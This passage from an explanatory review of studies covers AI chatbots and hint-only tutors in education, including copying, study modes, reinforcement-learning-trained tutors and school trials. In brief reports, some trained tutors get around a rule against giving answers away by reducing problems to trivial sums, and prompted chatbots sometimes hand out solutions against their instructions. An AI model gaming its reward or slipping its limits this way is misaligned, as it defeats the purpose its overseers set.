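The analysis therefore suggests that copying is more likely than errors to be the main cause, but errors could still have contributed substantially. A fourth group of classes could have settled the question by using a chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them out on request.

GPT-4's 51% success rate is also out of date. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, but pupils could still copy the answers.

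### When every answer was available and correct

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a type of chatbot that the Turkish school experiment did not include. They recruited 1,222 adults in the US for three online experiments, each about 15 minutes long. In the first two, participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solution to each problem in its instructions, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get a correct answer immediately. After 11 or 12 problems, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test.

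| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were weak at fractions could pass this check by copying from GPT-5. This rule and a separate attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left stronger members in the control group. The second experiment based exclusions on an unaided test at the start, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6. The smaller gap is 0.20 SD, close to the loss in the Turkish exam, even though GPT-5's answers were correct.

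Some of this loss may be due to reduced patience. Participants received the same pay whether they solved a problem or skipped it, and in the second experiment the AI group skipped 3 percentage points more of the final problems than the control group did. That difference could be due to chance, but it accounts for half of the 6-point gap. Pupils taking a graded exam would have more reason to keep trying, so the result may not fully apply to them.

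In the second experiment, 61% of the people with GPT-5 said they had used it mainly to get answers. These people later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and those who had not used it solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the starting test. But people chose how to use GPT-5, and those who wanted to finish quickly may have both asked for answers and put less effort into the last three problems.

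### Programming, history and homework

Unrestricted help has also lowered scores among professionals. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two tasks in Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. A randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

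The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27, a difference of about 15 percentage points, or 0.74 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin put the difference at 17%, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. The exact size matters little because the margin of error is wide with 26 people per group. The AI group was also not significantly faster, partly because some members spent several minutes writing their questions.

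Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used the assistant. Four people who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two people had the assistant write the code but then asked it questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86%. These groups are too small to establish how well each approach works, but the results suggest that asking for a finished answer need not prevent learning if the learner then studies it.

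In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, pupils had to understand a text, so there was no problem for the chatbot to solve. The analysis covered 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England. Each pupil spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two history passages, one about apartheid and one about the Cuban missile crisis. They all studied one passage with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the other, about half only took notes, while the rest took notes and also had the chatbot. Three days later, they took an unannounced test.

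Pupils in the first group remembered more from the passage they had taken notes on, scoring 10.8 out of 20 on factual questions, compared with 8.8 for the chatbot passage. They also did better on questions that required them to connect ideas, scoring 4.9 out of 12 compared with 4.0. In the other group, adding notes to the chatbot helped much less. Even so, 42% of the pupils who tried both methods preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average they rated the chatbot more helpful.

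Note-taking is a demanding comparison because it makes pupils select ideas and put them into words. Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read the passages, so using the chatbot may still have been better than reading alone. Pupils were also more used to taking notes than to studying with a chatbot.

Experiments like these last an hour or two at most, but *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county for 30 months. The researchers asked pupils when they had started using AI, rather than assigning it to them, and compared how scores changed over time for new users and for pupils who never used it.

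After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores fell by 18% on college entrance exams and 24% on high school entrance exams. The full loss took about two years to appear. The losses were concentrated among the 81% of users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI was doing the work. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had only small losses.

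These losses look too large to be caused entirely by AI. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 SD. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects inflates this figure, and that the loss within a single subject is about half as large. That is still more than three times the loss in the Turkish school.

The method assumes that, without AI, users' scores would have moved in parallel with those of non-users. A pupil who loses interest in school might start copying homework from AI and also stop revising, and the comparison would then count the harm from both as an effect of AI. By the end of the study, about 80% of pupils used AI, so those who never did may have been unusual in other ways. The link between fast homework and low exam scores has the same weakness. The study is therefore better evidence that pupils copy homework on a large scale than of how much copying lowers their exam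 scores.

### Experiments in which unrestricted help raised scores

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the computer labs could use AI and received a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o. The others could use the web and the college library but not AI. Everyone then took a short test without help, and returned about a week later for a longer test and a new essay.

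According to the July 2026 version of the paper, students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. On a longer test a week later, they scored 5.1 points higher. Both gains equal 0.27 SD because scores on the second test varied less. About a third of the students with access did not use AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

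The test results barely changed from the March 2026 version, in which the first gain was 0.25 SD and the second 0.27 SD. The essay results changed more. In March, Contractor and Reyes reported that graders preferred the essays written with AI. In July, they found little difference between the groups' first essays, but the AI group's later essays, written without help, scored higher for style and relevance to the question.

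Cheating may explain part of the initial 6.7-point gain. Students who had been allowed AI while studying were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the following test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for up to 2.2 points of the gain. Subtracting all 2.2 points leaves 4.5, close to the lead a week later, so a real gain of about 5 points is plausible.

Contractor and Reyes also used the chat logs to separate students who had AI explain things from those who had it do the work. The first group gained 0.44 SD on the immediate test and kept 0.29 SD a week later. The second group gained 0.33 SD and kept 0.19 SD, though the 0.19 could be due to chance. Both groups kept about three-fifths of their gain, although Contractor and Reyes treat the results as evidence that gains last when AI supports a student's own effort. The groups differed more clearly in their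 essays, where students who had AI do the work wrote much better with it but lost that advantage when they wrote without it.

Explanations from AI can also help with maths practice. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes summarise, adults practising maths online read explanations that GPT-4, instructed to act as a tutor, had written in advance. They did better on later problems than people who saw only the correct answers, and the explanations helped most when people had to attempt a problem before reading one. The experiment measured what an explanation adds to an answer. Participants had no chatbot, so it did not test what happens when learners can ask for answers instead of practising. Pardos and Bhandari's trial, in which learners gained from ChatGPT's screened solutions, also supports the value of good explanations.

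In two further experiments, university students studied new material. 190researchblog describes one by Fischer, Rau and Rilke in *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. In it, 334 students prepared for an economics exam and earned money for doing well. Some had only the textbook, while others also had a GPT-4 tutor. The blog reports that unrestricted access improved learning, and Contractor and Reyes put the gain at 0.34 SD. In the other experiment, *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had 572 students study a new topic with AI or with web browsing alone, and found no overall effect on an unaided exam.

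### Why asking for answers reduces learning

To find a line parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, a pupil must remember that parallel lines have the same slope, work out the slope and build an equation from it. Remembering the rule during practice makes it easier to remember in the exam. Strömberg and colleagues cite research in which people retained more after testing themselves than after passive study. A pupil who copies the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, doesn't practise remembering the rule, even if the copied working explains every step.

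Copying also removes mistakes that learners would have had to fix. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers without AI ran into more errors, and their biggest lead in the quiz was on questions about finding faults in code. Similarly, a pupil who takes the slope to be 2 during practice and discovers the mistake learns to rearrange the equation first, whereas a pupil who copies the answer may not make that mistake until the exam.

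Liu and colleagues suggest two more reasons why quick answers could make people give up sooner. People who have seen a problem solved in seconds may come to feel that several minutes of work is too much, and they miss the chance to find out what they can do alone. The experiments measured how often people skipped problems but did not test either explanation.

The Turkish pupils with GPT Base didn't notice the loss and thought they had learned as much as anyone else, so they had no particular reason to revise the topic again. In a subject that builds on itself, they could then fall further behind, because a pupil who missed slopes this month will struggle next month with the graphs that depend on them. This could be why the Chinese pupils' entrance exam scores kept falling for two years, if AI was the cause.

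### When help harms and when it teaches

| Experiment | What the AI could do | Comparator | When the test came | Unaided score, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Solve the practice problems | Textbook and notes | Straight after | 5 lower |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solve the practice problems | Practice alone | Straight after | 6 lower |
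| Shen and Tamkin | Write the program | Same task without AI | Straight after | About 15 lower |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Explain or summarise a text | Taking notes | Three days later | 10 lower on facts |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explain a topic, draft an essay | Web and library | Straight after and a week later | 7 higher, then 5 higher |
| Franco and colleagues | Help with a new topic | Web browsing | After studying | No overall difference |

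Much of this pattern is explained by whether the AI replaces practice or supplies information. In the Turkish school and in Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, the test required the same skill that the chatbot had used to solve problems for learners. At Middlebury, the test mostly measured students' knowledge of a topic, which ChatGPT could explain to them. ChatGPT could also draft the essay, but the test didn't measure drafting. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, which would help with a test of knowledge.

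The same student could therefore gain from asking a chatbot what a slope is and lose by asking it for ten answers about slopes. But Franco and colleagues' students were also learning about a new topic and did not gain overall, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this inference.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of earlier studies, also counts against the distinction. It found no significant difference between tasks that involved solving problems and those that involved acquiring knowledge. However, some of the results may reflect how students performed with AI help, as Yan and colleagues argue about another pooled analysis, and this could hide losses on problems that students solve alone.

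A second factor is whether students attempt a problem before they get help. Kumar and colleagues provide the best evidence for this because they decided who had to attempt the problems first. A student who has tried 3(x + 6) = 30 and got 8 can compare each line of an explanation with their own work and see where they went wrong, while one who reads the explanation first may find every line obvious and still be unable to produce it alone. The attempt doesn't seem essential, though, since explanations also helped people who read them first, and Shen and Tamkin's two highest-scoring AI users studied the code after the assistant had written it. All of these learners had to think through the solution at some point.

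Whether AI appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Kreijkes and colleagues compared a chatbot with note-taking, which is known to aid learning, while Contractor and Reyes compared one with ordinary web and library research. Students could easily learn more from a chatbot than from ordinary research, but less than from note-taking. For a pupil who would otherwise copy from a friend or leave the homework undone, even GPT Base might do no harm.

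The timing of the test matters because some effects last longer than others. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, when they would be most annoyed at its removal, and do not know whether the loss lasted even a few hours. The Turkish pupils also took each exam straight after practice, so their loss might later have faded, or grown as they forgot what little they had taken in. There is better evidence that the Middlebury gain lasts, because most of it remained after a week. But that gain came from a single study session, and students who use AI every day could change how they study in ways that no one-week experiment would detect.

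## Hint-only modes and other limits on help

The Turkish pupils who used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, avoided most or all of the drop in exam scores seen with GPT Base, but they scored no higher than pupils who had only a textbook. Limiting help can therefore prevent harm without adding any learning, though some other kinds of limit have done better.

### How a tutor can hold back

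The simplest limit is a hidden prompt, like GPT Tutor's, instructing the model to give hints and never the full solution. Nothing else stops the model from giving the answer. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, describe a chatbot for a university maths course that often answered homework questions outright in early tests. After they added such an instruction, students who pasted in a question got guidance instead, but a student who kept typing "Give me the answer" could still get the solution.

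A hint ladder releases help in stages. For a student who solved 3(x + 6) = 30 and got 8, the first hint might be to put 8 back into the equation. The second would point to the bracket, the third would explain that the 3 multiplies both terms, and the last would give the solution. A ladder works only if the student has to try again between hints. Otherwise, students can keep asking for hints until they get the answer. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research on older tutoring software that found some students abused hints in this way.

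Some tutors give no help until the student has attempted the problem. Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance*, tested this rule and three other kinds of guidance on 145 computer science students and then on 356 adults solving school maths problems online. Among the computer science students, those who had to attempt the problem first sent fewer irrelevant messages to the chatbot. In the online experiment, no kind of guidance made a significant difference to scores, but participants had the chatbot available when they were scored, so the results provide little evidence about learning.

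A stricter version removes the chat. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reviews mathematical proofs. The student pastes in a draft, and the model compares it with the instructor's solution, writes an overall comment and highlights the faulty passages. The student can revise and resubmit the proof but cannot type a question, so they cannot ask for the answer.

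These tutors all help only when a student asks, but the one tested in *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) stepped in after every mistake. When a learner submitted a wrong equation, a chat opened and the tutor asked a question about it. For its first six replies, the tutor had instructions to ask questions and withhold the answer. If the learner still had no correct equation after that, it received new instructions to give the answer and explain it.

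### Training a model to teach

Prompts can be unreliable because a model's training has usually rewarded it for answering questions. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to train a small open model as a tutor. The model tutored another language model, which played the student, on 10,000 maths problems, with eight separate conversations for each problem. The tutor received a score for each conversation, and the training made the kinds of reply that scored well more likely.

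The score had two parts. After the conversation, the simulated student tried the problem several times, and the tutor earned the share of attempts that were right. Judge models then read the conversation and objected if the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful in other ways. Any objection cost the tutor a penalty, λ:

score = share of attempts solved − λ (if a judge objects)

Suppose a simulated student solves the problem 80% of the time after the tutor gives away the answer and 50% of the time after good hints. With no penalty, giving the answer away scores 0.8 and hinting scores 0.5, so the tutor learns to give away answers. A penalty of 1.5 for giving the answer away lowers that score to −0.7, so the tutor learns to hint.

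Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained versions with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems. The middle column shows how much more often the simulated student solved a problem after tutoring than before it:

| Tutor | Rise in solving rate, percentage points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with penalty 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
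| Trained with penalty 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with penalty 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Trained only to satisfy the judges | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Rewarding immediate success produced a tutor that leaked nearly every answer. Stricter penalties for leaking generally reduced both leakage and success, although a penalty of 1.0 led to more leakage (18.4%) than one of 0.75. Some tutors also got around the rule, for example by reducing the problem to a sum like "2 + 3 = ?" for the student to complete.

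The drop in success may be less serious than it looks. The simulated student had access to the whole conversation when it attempted a problem, so copying a leaked answer counted as solving it. The middle column therefore measures assisted performance, and a tutor that scores 21 could teach either more or less than one that scores 36. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM, which almost never leaked answers, gave too little help to students who needed direct help. Only tests on real students could settle this, and they had run none. Adak and colleagues make the same point about the whole field, that showing a tutor keeps to a limit on help does not show that it benefits anyone.

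Training a model to teach can also make it worse at maths. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained the same small model to imitate conversations that the judges had approved, its score fell from 87% to 80% on primary school word problems and from 75% to 66% on competition problems. A version trained by reinforcement learning lost less than 2 points on either test. A developer who retrains a model to withhold answers should therefore measure its error rate again.

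### Study modes in commercial chatbots

OpenAI accepts that students can use the standard version of ChatGPT as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now all offer an alternative. Glasp's *AI study modes compared* (2026), a software company's guide, lists them as they stood in June 2026:

| Mode | Launched | Who can use it |
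|---|---|---|
| Claude's Learning Mode | April 2025, for universities and colleges | All users, through the settings |
| ChatGPT's Study Mode | July 2025 | All users, including those who pay nothing |
| Gemini's Guided Learning | August 2025 | All users, with limits on the free version |

Study Mode asks questions and gives hints instead of a full answer, while Guided Learning explains a concept in stages and checks understanding with short questions (*Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education*, 2025). At launch, Study Mode was a set of hidden instructions that OpenAI had written with teachers and scientists (Campus Technology, *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions*, 2025). OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later.

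Early testers found the modes clumsy. When Furze (2025), in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, asked for help with the word "synecdoche", the chatbot replied with a string of questions and then a quiz, without waiting for an answer. *TeachLM* (2025), a paper on a competing approach, reports that in dozens of test conversations, all three modes gave away answers, relied on multiple-choice questions and dealt poorly with confusion. These were informal tests of 2025 models, so the faults may have become less common, but nobody seems to have repeated the tests systematically.

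At least one large trial has tested a study mode. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* reports a trial that randomly assigned 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone either to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to continue with ordinary teaching. The analysis covered 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. The trial can show whether lessons with Guided Learning work better than ordinary lessons, but not whether the limit on help matters, because no class used Gemini without it. OpenAI is also running a randomised trial, but its *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes the purpose as validating a new set of tools for tracking how students learn over time. A direct test of limiting help would give some students Study Mode and others ordinary ChatGPT, then give both groups an exam without either.

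### A tutor that steps in after each error

Asher and colleagues' experiment gives the best evidence so far that guided questions can add to learning. They recruited 400 US adults who had failed to write an equation for a simple fencing problem. Each person then practised on three new problems, such as a yard that needs 500 feet of fencing and has a 10-foot gate. A randomly chosen quarter of them saw only the correct equation after each attempt. Another quarter also saw a general explanation, and a third quarter saw that explanation plus a few sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about their own mistake. The rest chatted with a tutor based on the same model, which questioned them until they found the answer or ran out of replies.

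Everyone then took a five-question test without help. Three of the questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one was the same type as the entry question, and one combined several skills.

| Feedback | Minutes of practice | Harder versions of practised problems | Type not practised | Combined problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation | 6.8 | 41% | 66% | 46% |
| General explanation | 6.8 | 48% | 64% | 41% |
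| Explanation of own mistake | 7.3 | 42% | 60% | 36% |
| Tutor's questions | 13.3 | 54% | 66% | 42% |

The tutored group corrected 131 of its 206 errors, or 64%, during the chats. On the harder versions of the practised problems, it scored 0.24 SD above the average of the two groups that read explanations. Asher and colleagues had publicly predicted that the questions would take much longer and bring no benefit, so they are less likely to have gone looking for this result.

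The gain is still uncertain. If the tutor made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The gap was about 12 points over personal explanations but only 6 over general ones. The gain did not extend to the other two questions, so people seem to have learned the practised skills better without becoming better at fencing problems in general.

A more serious problem is that people who only saw the correct equation took about half as long, so in 13 minutes they could have practised on five or six problems instead of three. The extra practice might have helped them as much as the tutor's questions did. Asher and colleagues think the questions would still help more for learners with many gaps in their knowledge, but they have not tested this.

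They also found no evidence that a personal explanation taught more than a general one, or that either reliably taught more than the correct equation alone. This counts against the idea that AI tutors help mainly by explaining each student's own mistake. The tutored group had to keep trying until an equation was right, which may have mattered more than the quality of the questions. Software without a language model could also require repeated attempts, and developers could write questions for the most common mistakes in advance.

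### Rules for the student instead of the chatbot

Amanlou and colleagues tried to change how students used a chatbot, rather than the chatbot itself. Their four-week summer course in probability and statistics at the University of Tehran had three groups. One practised without AI and another used GPT-4o mini freely. The third, guided group used the same chatbot but received training and weekly reminders to ask for reasoning and single hints, check the replies and try problems themselves. Students took all quizzes and the final exam without help.

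Guidance changed students' behaviour somewhat. Coders checked students' chats against six rules, and students in the guided group followed 3.2 on average, compared with 2.4 for those with free access. But only 41% of the coded chats from students counted as guided included requests for step-by-step hints.

| Group | Last practice assignment | Last quiz | Final exam two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
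| No AI | 52% | 50% | 56% |
| Free use | 66% | 57% | 56% |
| Guided use | 52% | 73% | 70% |

The guided group scored 14 points higher than the free-use group on the final exam, which would be a large difference if it were real. However, the analysis covered only 37 students, and the 95% interval runs from 1 point behind to 29 points ahead.

The way Amanlou and colleagues formed the groups is an even bigger problem. They balanced the groups by hand on early scores instead of assigning students at random. Before comparing results, they moved two students who had ignored the rules out of the guided group and two who had behaved like guided students into it. Students who follow study advice are probably more diligent anyway, so the guided group could have come out ahead even if the rules didn't help anyone learn. Amanlou and colleagues accept that the results can't show cause and effect. The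 experiment does justify running a larger, randomised one.

### Chat and proof feedback at Carnegie Mellon

The 2025 and 2026 papers by Chen and colleagues describe the same experiment, in a discrete mathematics course at Carnegie Mellon University. After the first midterm exam, 77 randomly selected students got access to both the hint-only chatbot and the proof reviewer. Another 78 got access after the second midterm. On the homework in between, the first group averaged 99.6% and the second 96.6%. After adjustment for earlier homework, the gap was 2.7 points, and it disappeared once everyone had access.

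The exams showed no such benefit. After adjustment for first-midterm scores, the group with early access scored 2.3 points lower on the second midterm, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As in other studies, students did better work with the chatbot but no better without it, even though this chatbot had instructions to withhold answers. The comparison is imperfect because the course let students use other resources for homework, and some of those still waiting for access may have used ordinary ChatGPT.

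After adjusting for students' confidence and previous exam mark, Chen and colleagues found that those who sent more messages to the chatbot scored lower on the third midterm, by about 3 points per 100 messages. They detected no link between use of the proof reviewer and marks on that exam. In the earlier version of the paper, they also reported that less confident students used the reviewer more before the final exam, and that this use was associated with higher marks.

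These results don't show that feedback on written work is safer than chat, because every student had both tools and chose how much to use each. Students who are stuck have more to ask a chatbot, and students who already have a draft can use a reviewer, so the difference may come from which students used each tool more. A trial that gave each tool to a separate group would be easy to run and much more informative.

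The papers also seem inconsistent on whether the chatbot kept to its limit. The 2025 version shows it giving a solution to a student who insisted. For the 2026 version, two coders read 80 randomly chosen sessions and found that the chatbot had followed its instructions in all of them. Both can be true if it rarely gave solutions. If it did so in 3.7% of sessions, a random sample of 80 would include none of those sessions about one time in twenty.

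### Doing the work without giving the answer

A tutor that withholds the answer can still do the student's thinking. For 3(x + 6) = 30, it could ask the student for 3 times x, 3 times 6, 30 minus 18 and 12 divided by 3. The student would reach x = 4 through four easy calculations without ever deciding what the 3 multiplies, and a check for answer leakage would not flag the exchange.

*When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, introduces TutorMoments, a test for this kind of excessive help. Experienced maths teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions with US pupils in grades 2 to 7 and marked moments when the tutor should have made the problem easier or asked more of the pupil. At 520 of these moments, a language model took over as the tutor for three messages, with another model playing the pupil. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the tutoring model had done what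 was needed without helping too much.

Seven models took the test with two different prompts. The plain one told them to use what they knew about great tutoring. The detailed one explained when to support a pupil, when to push and what too much help looks like. These are the results for three of the models, with the plain prompt first:

| Tutor | Gave suitable support | Pushed the pupil when ready | Avoided too much help |
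|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62%, then 86% | 21%, then 83% | 46%, then 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72%, then 89% | 16%, then 65% | 60%, then 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27%, then 77% | 5%, then 53% | 17%, then 67% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

With the plain prompt, the models rarely raised the demands on a pupil who was ready for more, and most of them helped too much at least half the time. A student who types "act as my tutor" into a chatbot may get similar help. Every model did better with the detailed prompt, but that prompt also described what the test would reward, so the figures for it probably overstate how well the models tutor.

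Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026) explains that the human scores are not a fair benchmark, because the teachers had looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better. The judge also recognised pushes less reliably than support, catching only 55% of the pushes that teachers had noted. It may have favoured its own style too, since Claude Opus 4.8 was both the judge and the model that scored highest for pushing pupils. Because the pupils were simulated, the test can't show whether tutors that score well teach more.

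The detailed prompt also made the models repetitive. They asked pupils to justify their answers about three to five times as often as the human tutors, who were more likely to step back and let pupils work alone. Pupils who already understand a topic don't need to keep explaining it, and teachers in the LearnLM trial often edited drafts for this reason.

### When students stop asking or go elsewhere

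A limit on help also fails if students don't use the tutor. In a school trial of Khanmigo that Asher and colleagues cite, students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. A tutor that intervenes after each mistake avoids this problem, at least while the student stays on the platform.

Frustration is a plausible reason to leave, but guided questions don't always cause it. Asher and colleagues expected their tutored group to find the session more of a burden, but it reported less frustration and less effort than the groups that read explanations, even though it spent nearly twice as long practising. Participants received the answer after six replies at most, and they were paid for a single session. Teenagers trying to finish their maths homework may feel differently about guided questions.

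Furze points out that nothing stops a frustrated or bored student from leaving Study Mode, and suggests that schools might eventually be able to lock it on. Even then, the student could open another chatbot, and many teenagers already use AI to get answers.

How often students switch is unknown, because none of these experiments measured it. Chen and colleagues did not track what else their students used. Asher and colleagues excluded 10 people, about 2% of those who finished, because their typing suggested that they had used AI to cheat. Some people therefore seem to use outside help even in a 20-minute study, but the 2% figure is a poor estimate for homework, where the temptation is greater and nobody checks keystrokes.

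Switching could easily matter more than leakage. Suppose a tutor gives away the answer to 5% of problems, and a student takes one in five of the remaining problems to an ordinary chatbot. The student then gets ready-made answers to 24% of the problems:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.20) = 0.24

A perfectly strict tutor would lower the overall copying rate only to 20%, and would raise it if the strictness drove more students away. Giving the answer after several real attempts might therefore lead to less copying than never giving it. The software would have to check that the attempts were real, or students would learn to type "don't know" repeatedly to get the answer.

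### Wrong hints and wrong answers

Limits on help also change the errors a tutor makes and how easily students notice them. The argument for this rests mostly on reasoning, because none of these experiments compared wrong hints with wrong answers.

A student can check a full solution to 3(x + 6) = 30 by substituting the answer into the equation. A hint makes fewer claims than a solution, so the tutor has fewer chances to state something false, but most hints depend on a correct diagnosis. Suppose the tutor tells a student who got 8 to recheck the subtraction. The student sees that 30 − 6 is 24 and may decide that 8 was right. An auditor who counted only false statements would pass this hint because it contains no false calculation.

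Current models are also worse at diagnosing students' mistakes than at solving problems, so a hint-only tutor relies more on their weaker skill. If a tutor solved 98% of problems correctly but found the student's mistake only 80% of the time, 2% of its solutions would be wrong, but up to 20% of its hints could point to the wrong place. Training a model to withhold answers doesn't necessarily improve its diagnosis. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' tests, the small model scored 0.39 out of 1 for locating a student's mistake before training and about 0.36 afterwards. Adak and colleagues note that feedback aimed at a particular mistake can be vague, wrong or too revealing.

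The experiments with the most encouraging results removed much of this risk. GPT Tutor, the model in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, and Asher and colleagues' tutor all had the correct answer in their instructions. Asher and colleagues also used an ordinary program, rather than the language model, to check each equation. A study mode that helps with a student's own homework usually has neither safeguard, so its hints could be wrong much more often.

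Some hints, such as "Put 8 back into the equation" or a request to explain a step, are useful whatever the student did wrong, so a tutor can give them without diagnosing the mistake. In one of Asher and colleagues' chats, a learner had left a whole side of the yard out of the perimeter. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then how the gate changed it. The learner replied that the gate removed that side. This revealed the misunderstanding, and the tutor could then ask whether the gate really took up the entire side.

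A hint ladder could start with checks and open questions like these and name a specific mistake only after the student had shown some working. Ending with the full solution would also limit the damage from a bad hint, because the student could compare the solution with their own work. If the tutor never gives the answer, a student wrongly told to check the subtraction may never find out that the bracket was the problem.

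## Trials and records from schools and universities

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session or a few weeks, and many paid or supervised people to practise. During an ordinary school year, students can ignore an AI tutor, and trials that run for a term or longer measure how much they learn when they have that choice. The gains in these trials are mostly smaller than in short experiments, and in one trial grades fell.

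### Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils, in grades 6 to 8, were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy's website, which picked exercises to match each pupil's latest test scores. Pupils could open a chat with Khanmigo at any time, and Khan Academy had set it up to give hints and questions instead of answers.

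The other grades continued with their usual remedial lessons. Fourteen of the 18 schools used other maths software in at least some of those lessons, so this was a much stronger comparison group than one receiving no help.

All the pupils took the same standardised maths test each term. In the first year, pupils in the grades with Khanmigo gained 0.02 SD more than the others, which could easily be chance. In the second year, when pupils practised more, they gained 0.08 SD more. The average over both years was 0.06 SD a year, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The evidence for this gain is modest, because the gain is statistically significant at the 5% level when measured term by term but not when measured over whole school years.

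These averages include pupils who caught up and left the remedial sessions, as about 40% of those in the analysis had done by spring 2026. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a full year in the sessions would have had an effect of 0.14 SD in the second year. They divided the second-year result by the share of time that pupils spent in the sessions, so the estimate is too high if pupils kept benefiting after they left. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, calls 0.14 SD the number to focus on. He says Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the trial.

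The trial can't show how much of the gain came from Khanmigo, because no group used Khan Academy without it. But practice alone could explain the whole gain, which works out at 0.0072 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without an AI tutor found 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that got the most out of their practice. Among the pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills improved more on the test. Once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for the number of skills mastered, the number of chats made no difference.

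Pupils seldom used the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low matched Khanmigo's message records to the exercises of 563 pupils in the second year. Nearly all of them (96%) tried it at least once, but the median pupil sent a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were brief:

| Pupil's message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
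| Answer to one of Khanmigo's questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Unrelated to the maths | 9.3% |

A pupil who is paying full attention will answer "18" when a tutor asks "What is 3 times 6?", so the short answers are not necessarily a sign of laziness.

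### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

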